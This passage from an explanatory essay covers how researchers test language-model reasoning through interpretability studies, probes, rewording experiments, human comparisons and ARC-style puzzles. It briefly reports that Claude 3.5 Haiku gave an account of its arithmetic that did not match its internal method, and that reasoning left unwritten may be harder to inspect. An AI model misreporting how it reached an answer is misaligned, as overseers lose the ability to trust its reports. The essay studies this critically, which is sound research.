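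The researchers identified the parts that mattered by patching one at a time, then looked at single neurons, the small units that make up much of each layer. In the middle and late layers of Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce the right answers. Many responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the probability of the numbers in that range. Each neuron slightly raised the probability of the right answer, and together they usually made it the most likely token.

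The researchers sorted 91% of the important neurons into such rules. That figure depends partly on their criterion, which counted a neuron if its activity overlapped with a rule's pattern by more than 60%. The experiments that switched neurons off are stronger evidence. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on questions the rule applied to, and by less on other questions. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer whose rules fitted the question reduced accuracy to almost zero.

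The researchers also compared questions that Llama 3 8B got right with ones it got wrong. On average, slightly more neurons applied to the questions it got wrong, so the model did not lack rules for them, but those neurons gave the right answer a little less support.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. They note that these models read a number such as 226 as one token, whereas the school method needs separate digits. A model that reads one digit at a time might add differently.

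### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. Its neurons are hard to interpret because each usually responds to many unrelated things, so the team trained a second network to imitate them using 30 million features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a number ending in 9. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others, then tested the result by changing the activity in Claude itself.

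When Claude completed "36+59=", two routes ran in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get about 92. The other used only the last digits, adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 to get a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gave 95.

When asked how it got the answer, Claude wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers found that it had used the same two routes to get the answer in that conversation, and they found no sign of the method it described. They suggest that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, and separately learns to do it. Claude wrote this explanation after it had answered, so the example is evidence against trusting a model's account of a finished calculation. It is weaker evidence about steps written before an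 answer, because those can affect the result.

Claude also used the rule about last digits outside explicit sums. The same feature was active when it completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* with the year 1995, which requires adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, Claude's prediction changed to 1998.

### When partial rules make up a procedure

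Partial rules that may sound like shortcuts can combine into an exact method. Suppose we divide the numbers from 0 to 99 into 20 groups of five, so that 36 falls in 35–39 and 59 in 55–59. From the groups alone, we can tell that the sum of 36 and 59 lies between 90 and 98. The range for any two groups contains nine consecutive numbers, so no two of them have the same last digit. The last digits 6 and 9 make the sum end in 5, which leaves only 95.

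This method needs a table of 400 rough sums (20 × 20) and one of 100 last digits, and it gets all 10,000 sums right. It is still a procedure, because each step follows from facts about addition. The school method also relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums. Claude's two routes resemble this method, although nobody has shown that Claude's rough estimate is always close enough.

The rules in Llama 3 are less clearly a procedure. If one set of neurons favours results from 150 to 180 and another favours numbers ending in 8, then 158, 168 and 178 are all still possible. The choice among them depends on the total support each gets once other rules are added, so the model can pick a wrong answer even when every rule involved is true. But it would also be misleading to call this a shortcut, because these neurons respond to properties of the actual result, whereas a shortcut such as answering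 "true" when a list of rules is long skips the inference that the question requires.

Carrying works for numbers of any length, but a collection of rules for results up to 1,000 doesn't cover larger ones. An evaluator won't discover this limit by asking new questions of the same size if the rules cover nearly all of them, but probably will by testing longer numbers.

### Steps that are never written

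A model may also take intermediate steps without writing them down. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have learned to associate Dallas with Austin directly.

The researchers found features for Texas that linked Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed these features and activated the ones for California, taken from the same question about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer, so Claude must have been able to use the state as an intermediate step.

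However, a direct route from Dallas to Austin was also active, so the model could have both inferred the answer and recalled it. The two steps rely on familiar facts, so this is a very small piece of reasoning.

In a medical example with a less obvious step, Claude read about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure and other symptoms, and had to suggest one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not name. Features for pre-eclampsia were active, and when the researchers suppressed them, Claude instead suggested decreased appetite, which fits the gallbladder problems it had also represented. In another case, Claude suggested asking about chest pain, and the researchers could not tell whether it had weighed the two possible diagnoses.

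In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for unwritten planning in a model whose training data they controlled completely. They trained a small GPT-2-style model on generated school math problems, such as finding the number of backpacks in each classroom. Each problem listed many quantities in random order, some of them irrelevant. To keep the arithmetic easy, numbers wrapped around to 0 after 22, as on a 23-hour clock.

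The model solved 99% of new problems of the same kind. After training on solutions of up to 21 operations, it also solved problems that needed 28 to 32, though accuracy fell to about 80% on the hardest. The models that Zhao and colleagues trained on four-letter strings failed on five-letter ones. More varied training may explain much of the difference, because Ye's problems had at least 90 trillion possible solution patterns.

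The model's solutions almost never included an unnecessary step, so it had to identify the relevant quantities before it began writing. Probes confirmed this by predicting, from the model's internal state at the end of the question, which quantities the solution would need, with about 99% accuracy. Probes trained on a network with random weights did much worse, so the information came from the model's training.

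Ye and colleagues read the activity but did not change it in these tests, so the probes alone don't show that the model used the information. The model's mistakes are better evidence that it did. When the question was altered to make unnecessary steps more likely, the probes classified 90% to 98% of quantities correctly. But among the unnecessary quantities the model calculated, they marked only 17% to 49% as unnecessary. The model's activity therefore often contained the same mistake as its solution, sometimes before it started writing.

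The probes also detected which quantities depended on which others, even for quantities that the question didn't need. Ye and colleagues see this as a sign of a more general skill. It also shows that a probe can find information the answer doesn't require.

### Why small rewordings flip answers

Internal evidence could also explain why models fail on reworded questions. A wrong answer may come from a broken procedure or from a guess that almost any change would disturb. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, looked for the causes in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They made 677 pairs of GSM8k problems by either changing the characters' names or rewriting numbers, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". A pair counted as a flip if the model got the original right and the variant wrong.

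They then took 60 flips from each model and patched activity from the original problem into the run on the variant, one layer at a time, at the places where the two differed.

| Model | Flips, new names | Flips, rewritten numbers | Flips undone by patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 3 of 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 0 of 60 |

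The flip rates don't show how much accuracy fell, because they leave out problems that went from wrong to right. A model with a 75% chance of getting any wording of a problem right will flip on 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 19% of pairs, even if the new wording is no harder. Chance flips could therefore account for most of the effect of new names. But they can't exceed 25% on average, whatever the model's accuracy, so the rewritten numbers must have made the problems harder for the models or affected the scoring. For example, a program that expected "18" might reject "18 dollars". Reading some of the flipped answers would show whether this happened.

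The patching results differ between the models by far more than chance would explain. In Llama, restoring the activity at one layer was usually enough to bring back the right answer. In nearly all cases in Mistral and Qwen, no single layer was enough. Han, Rizk and Santosh call Llama's failures localised, Mistral's distributed and Qwen's entangled. They distinguish Mistral from Qwen by which kind of component restored more answers when switched off.

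That last test is less reliable, because a flip counted as undone if switching off a component in any one of about 30 layers restored the right answer. If each attempt had a 2% chance of doing so by accident, nearly half the flips would appear undone (1 − 0.98^32 ≈ 48%). Running the same test on problems that a model gets wrong in both wordings would show how often the right answer appears by accident.

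The researchers also tried to repair the models. Their best method corrected 12.2% of the flips in Llama, 7.2% in Qwen and 5.2% in Mistral. They take this to confirm that the three types predict how hard a failure is to fix. But each type was represented by only one model, so any other difference between the models could explain the order. The gap between Llama and Qwen could also be chance. The low rates also show that locating a failure is far from understanding it. Patching worked on most of Llama's flips because it supplied activity from a run that had already succeeded.

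Han, Rizk and Santosh examined only the point where the model gives its answer, and they acknowledge that the problem may start earlier, in the written steps. So their results don't show whether the rewordings disrupted the models' reasoning, reading of the question, or guessing.

### How much of a model these methods explain

Most of this evidence comes from small or old models. Nanda's network had one layer, and Ye and colleagues warn against assuming that their findings apply to models like GPT-4. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a commercial product, but current models are much more capable and often write thousands of tokens before they answer. Each diagram by Lindsey and colleagues explains the choice of a single token.

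The examples from Claude are also hand-picked. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they present are successes. Even in those, they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their diagrams describe the imitation network, which doesn't match Claude exactly, and they copy Claude's pattern of attention to earlier tokens without explaining it. The examples show that a model can reason through an unwritten step, but not how often it does.

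Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain a network fully by breaking it into understandable parts. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses more on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because it needs to investigate unwanted behaviour in current models and catch it as it happens. Google DeepMind's team, which includes Nanda, described a similar move away from full reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Others still study the parts themselves. The research company Goodfire argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) that neurons are easier to interpret than most researchers had assumed.

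Another reason for the change at Anthropic is that written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Outside evaluators can examine internal activity only in open models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, 2026) describe an improved tool for reading the intermediate concepts in a model's activity and have published the code. Anyone who uses it to find an unwritten step still has to change that step and see whether the answer changes.

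## Comparing the model with people

Psychologists cannot record everything in a person's brain or copy its activity from one moment to another, so they work out how people think mostly from what people do. When they study babies or animals, they risk the same two errors as an evaluator of language models: crediting the subject with an ability it lacks, and denying one it has. Their methods can also help evaluators find out how people would do on the same test as a model, which the model's score alone doesn't show.

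### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence (what someone can do) from performance (what they do on a given occasion) to explain why fluent speakers make mistakes. Someone who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that anyone comparing people with machines needs the same distinction.

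Firestone gives examples from research on babies and a chimpanzee. Babies may drop their toys because they don't understand gravity or because they can't control their hands well. To separate these explanations, researchers showed them objects that either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The babies looked longer at the floating objects, which suggests that they expected unsupported objects to fall. A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for speaking English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar.

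To make a comparison fair, a tester can give the machine people's limits, give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each. Firestone and a colleague gave people the limits of image-recognition networks, which had to choose from a fixed list of labels. The networks had confidently labelled a pattern of visual noise "crossword puzzle", which seemed unlike anything a person would do. When people had to choose from a list too, they picked the networks' labels more often than chance would predict.

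In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) call it "auxiliary oversight" to assume that a model's failure always means it lacks the competence. The opposite risk is that testers will excuse any failure by assuming the model has the competence. To avoid that, a tester should name the obstacle, remove it and see whether the score rises. Testers should do the same when they test people. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against the double standard of expecting near-perfect performance from a model while treating people's mistakes as mere slips.

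### Extra demands and unequal training

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured how much a test's format can hide a model's abilities. They gave 13 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the same problems in more and less demanding formats. One grammar item paired "Rachelle had bought that chair" with "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the more demanding format, the model had to answer a question about which sentence was more correct. In the less demanding format, the researchers checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability.

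Models generally did better when they didn't have to answer a question about grammar, and the gap tended to be larger for smaller models. Hu and Frank found the same pattern when models predicted the last word of a passage and when they completed number patterns. They also tested models on trick questions, where the trend with size was not statistically significant. One example is how much a coat costs if it and a chair cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer is $3, but the right one is $1.50.

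Guessing could produce part of this pattern. In the number patterns and trick questions, the easier format offered a choice of answers, so random guessing would still get some right. The grammar test is better evidence because guessing gives 50% in both formats.

The gap was smaller for larger models, so format probably matters less for today's strongest models, but other obstacles can remain. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, give the example of 100,100,100 + 999,999. A model reads digits in groups, which may not line up between the two numbers. Grouping the digits from the right can greatly improve accuracy, which would not happen if the model couldn't add.

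In some comparisons, people get more help than the models. Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, re-examined a study in which people had handled nested sentences better than language models. In a sentence such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are old", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", not with the nouns in between. The people, unlike the models, had received instructions and practised with feedback. Lampinen gave large models a short prompt that contained much less than the people's training, and the models outperformed the people. The earlier data also suggested that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences before they practised.

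### Content effects in people

Comparisons also go wrong if the tester assumes that people reason from the logical form of a problem and ignore its content. The psychologist Peter Wason devised a well-known test of this in the 1960s. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Participants have to say which cards they need to turn over to check the rule.

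The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose A and 4, or A alone, and typically about one in ten gets it right.

In an everyday version, the cards stand for four customers in a bar. One is drinking beer, one is drinking cola, one is 22 and one is 16, and the rule is that beer drinkers must be adults. Most people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logical form is the same. Psychologists disagree about why. One explanation is that the task is different, because people in the bar version look for someone breaking a rule, whereas in the original they test whether a rule is true.

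Ishita Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues ran parallel experiments on language models and found similar effects. The models judged syllogisms more accurately when logic and common belief agreed, and they did better on card problems with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. So doing worse when a tester replaces familiar content with abstract symbols doesn't distinguish a model from a person. But a model may remember the bar version of the card problem, which is in many textbooks, so a tester has to write new everyday rules.

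### Soup on the table

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) wrote 433 short questions about everyday cause and effect, each with two possible answers, and used them to test 142 people and 46 language models. Each person answered 55 questions, so each question got about 18 human answers. People's mean accuracy was 0.71; guessing would give 0.50. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.87.

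People's accuracy depended on details that should have made no difference, or only a small one:

| What the question was about | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| An object's state, such as wet or dry | The action changes it: 92% | The action doesn't change it: 79% |
| An object's position | The action changes it: 88% | The action doesn't change it: 70% |
| North, south, east or west of someone | A distant place, such as Milwaukee: 64% | A nearby object, such as a painting: 58% |
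| In front of, behind, left or right of someone | A distant place: 75% | A nearby object: 67% |

In one question, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the task is to choose whether the soup gets warmer or colder. People and models did well on this. When the soup was on the table instead, both often failed to answer "colder". Yet people did well when they were told that the soup got colder and were asked where it had been. They evidently knew that a stove doesn't heat soup on a table, but whether their answers showed it depended on how they were asked.

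Changing only the food had an even larger effect in a later set of questions. When coffee was on the table, 79% of people said it would get colder, compared with fewer than 1% when it was stew.

The models tended to make the same mistakes as people. Gemma 4 12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, matched people most closely. Across the 22 combinations of question type and format, its preference for the right answer correlated with people's accuracy at 0.89. In the later set, where only the object changed, the correlation was only 0.40. Random guessing doesn't explain people's errors. When 70 other people were given a second look at questions they had got wrong, they tended to repeat the mistake, and some wrote justifications for it.

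Studdiford and Lupyan then looked inside the models at attention heads (which they also call "neurons"), the parts that carry information from one token to another. They altered each question in two ways, by changing the relation ("north" to "south"), which changes the right answer, and by changing the objects (a painting to a mountain), which doesn't. By patching each head's activity from the altered question into the original, they found which heads responded more to the relation and which more to the objects.

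The activity of the object-sensitive heads predicted people's accuracy better. When the researchers switched those heads off, Gemma's answers quickly stopped resembling people's. Switching off the relation-sensitive heads reduced the resemblance less than switching off heads at random. A group of 15 models showed the same pattern.

### Whether everyday reasoning is pattern matching

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and language models rely heavily on pattern matching for everyday reasoning. On this view, people and models draw on all the details of a situation, including those that are logically irrelevant. For example, stew is usually heated on a stove, so learning that the stove came on suggests that the stew is warm. Studdiford and Lupyan argue that pattern matching is usually a good method, because the details do matter in most everyday problems. If being influenced by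 such details meant that a model wasn't really reasoning, then people wouldn't really be reasoning either.

That last argument is sound, so odd mistakes alone don't show that a model isn't reasoning, though people often assume they do. The evidence that people and models share a mechanism is weaker. The researchers could switch off parts of the models but not of the people, so for people they had only the answers. A model trained on human writing might learn to predict what people would say, including their mistakes, by a very different process. The researchers did control for how common the word sequences were, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation.

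The switching-off experiment also has a possible confound. The object-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers, where damage can affect everything that follows, and switching them off also lowered the models' accuracy. Any method of answering has to take in what is on the table, so the heads may matter only for reading the question. Switching off random heads from the same layers and comparing the effects would show whether the object-sensitive heads do more than that.

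Some of the human errors may come from how people interpret the question rather than from faulty inference. A reader who learns that Ali turned on the stove may assume that the writer mentioned it for a reason, and picture the stew being heated. When fewer than 1% of people give the official answer, the rest have probably understood the question differently from its author. Content would still affect their answers, but by changing how they interpret the situation.

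One of the predictions also fits the results poorly. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that a painting calls to mind a room, where people don't think in compass directions, while a city calls to mind a map. That would explain why cities were easier with "north". But it also predicts that nearby objects would be easier than distant places with "in front of" and "behind", and people did better with distant places there too.

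The model that best matched people, Gemma 4 12B, was weak, with a mean accuracy of only 0.61. The models that outscored people resembled them less because they avoided people's mistakes. So the similarity is little evidence of how the strongest models answer. Studdiford and Lupyan think the strongest models probably match patterns more skilfully, but say they couldn't inspect those models. But DeepSeek-R1's parameters are public, and Boppana and colleagues have already trained probes on it, so someone could repeat the experiment on that model.

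Everyday causal guesses also differ from proofs. The questions were about which of two outcomes was more likely, and a familiar association is often enough to answer that. An association can suggest a step in a proof, but the step still has to follow logically, and models have written long proofs in which a computer checked every step. Studdiford and Lupyan note that people need learned procedures and pen and paper for formal problems, and that someone who gets one of the causal questions wrong can step back and see the mistake. Their results are good evidence about quick judgements in familiar situations, but they don't show that all reasoning works the same way.

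### Mitchell's six principles

Studies of babies and animals have long had to deal with rival explanations like these. Mitchell (2026), in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, draws six principles from that work for people who test AI:

| Principle | Example |
|---|---|
| Be aware of your own tendency to see human traits | A monkey that seems to smile is terrified |
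| Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run controls for other explanations | The horse Hans, and babies who seemed to prefer a helpful puppet |
| Vary the test | People solved letter puzzles about as well with a reordered alphabet, but GPT models did substantially worse |
| Be curious about the mechanism | Many children can count aloud before they understand numbers as quantities |
| Separate performance from competence | Babies who don't search for a hidden toy may know it still exists but forget to search or be unable to coordinate the movements |
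| Study the errors and welcome negative results | GPT-4 made more errors when the right answer was improbable text |

Mitchell's examples of varying the test and studying errors come from AI research, but the dispute about puppets also illustrates both principles. In a 2007 experiment, babies watched a wooden circle with googly eyes try to climb a hill. A triangle pushed it up in one scene, and a square pushed it down in another. Almost all the babies then reached for the triangle, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer those who help.

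In 2012 another group noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top, which happened only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the hindering scene, the babies preferred the hinderer. When the circle bounced in both scenes, the babies chose each puppet about half the time. The original study's first author replied in 2015 that the new scenes might have made the circle's goal harder to see. In 2024 a much larger replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

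Mitchell regrets that this kind of exchange is rare in AI research, where conferences tend to dismiss replications as lacking novelty. The argument over Apple's puzzles is one exception. It took months instead of years and also revealed a flaw in the original test.

### Right grids from unintended rules

Mitchell's group applied several of these principles to abstract grid puzzles in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The study used 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, a collection built around simple ideas such as "inside and outside". The researchers asked three reasoning models for the rule as well as the finished grid. People saw the puzzles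 only as images, while the models saw each one either as an image or as text, with a number from 0 to 9 for each colour.

In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the rarest numbers, put them in order and chose the second smallest. That rule fitted all the examples and happened to give the right answer, but it depended on which number stood for which colour.

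These are the scores with a medium amount of reasoning and access to Python. In the last column, the models were given text puzzles and people were given image puzzles.

| | Right grid, text | Right grid, images | Intended rule, images | Share of right grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% | about 27% |
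| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 14.4% | about 19% |
| People | not tested | 73% | incomplete | about 7% |

When the puzzles were presented as text, o3 scored slightly higher than people but was much more likely to solve them with a rule the designers hadn't intended. With images, the models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, partly because they misjudged the size of the grids. The scores therefore overstated the models' abstract reasoning with text and understated it with images.

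The gap between 27% and 7% is less certain than it looks. Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with right answers. If all of those rules were unintended or wrong, people's share would rise from 7% to about 26%. That is unlikely, but the true figure could be well above 7%. People also could not use patterns in the colour numbers, because they never saw the numbers. Giving some people the text version would show how many take the same shortcut.

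The rule a model states may also not be what produced its grid. The rule and the grid matched in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined, which is some evidence that the rule produced the grid, but not proof. The rules also varied between attempts. When each model tried 48 puzzles three times, its rule fell into the same category all three times in only 54% to 56% of the eligible cases.

The human score depends on the procedure. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) describes an earlier evaluation in which people scored 91% on the same collection. Beger and colleagues counted only the first attempt, which may explain some of the difference. The o3 model scores slightly above their human figure of 73% but far below 91%.

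Newer models get more grids right, so Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested whether models could also use a puzzle's rule in other ways. Besides solving each puzzle, five models had to write a program for its rule, judge whether new input-output pairs followed it, make up a pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output. They produced the right grid for 63% to 89% of the puzzles but passed all five additional tests for only 21% to 58%. MiniMax M2.5 got more grids right than Kimi K2.5 (73% against 63%) but passed all five additional tests about half as often.

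Part of that drop comes from requiring five right answers instead of one, as with the families in Humanity's First Exam. The models also started a new conversation for each test, so they had to find the rule again each time. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop with ten new grids per puzzle. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles and all ten in 23%.

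Neither of these 2026 studies measured how people would do under the same strict scoring. If someone had a 73% chance of passing each of five tests, and their mistakes were independent, they would have only a 21% chance of passing all five. The results show that one correct grid is weak evidence of a dependable rule, but they don't show that people's rules are more dependable.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

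1. Use the same items. Write new ones, so that neither side has seen them, and present them in the same form. If the model reads numbers where people see colours, test some people on the numbers too.
2. Give the same instructions, including any examples, practice, feedback and tools. If the model has to reply with a single letter, so should the people. Ask both sides to explain some of their answers, which helps to find questions that they understood differently.
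3. Allow the same time to think. Seconds and tokens are not interchangeable, so test both sides once with quick answers and once with as much time as they want. The altered-riddle study probably gave people an advantage here.
4. Compare errors as well as scores, question by question.

Unlike an algorithm, people tire, so a long test may measure their patience, as Cowley, Natter and colleagues point out in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (2022). The tester should give each person only a short part of the test, report how widely people's scores vary as well as the average, and check that nobody used a chatbot.

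A comparison of errors has to allow for chance. If a person and a model each get 80% of the questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so they will match on 68%. If they match on 90%, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, so they mostly find the same questions hard. The tester can then check whether they also give the same wrong answers. Questions that nearly everyone gets wrong may be faulty, while those that only the model gets wrong are the best ones to rewrite and test again.
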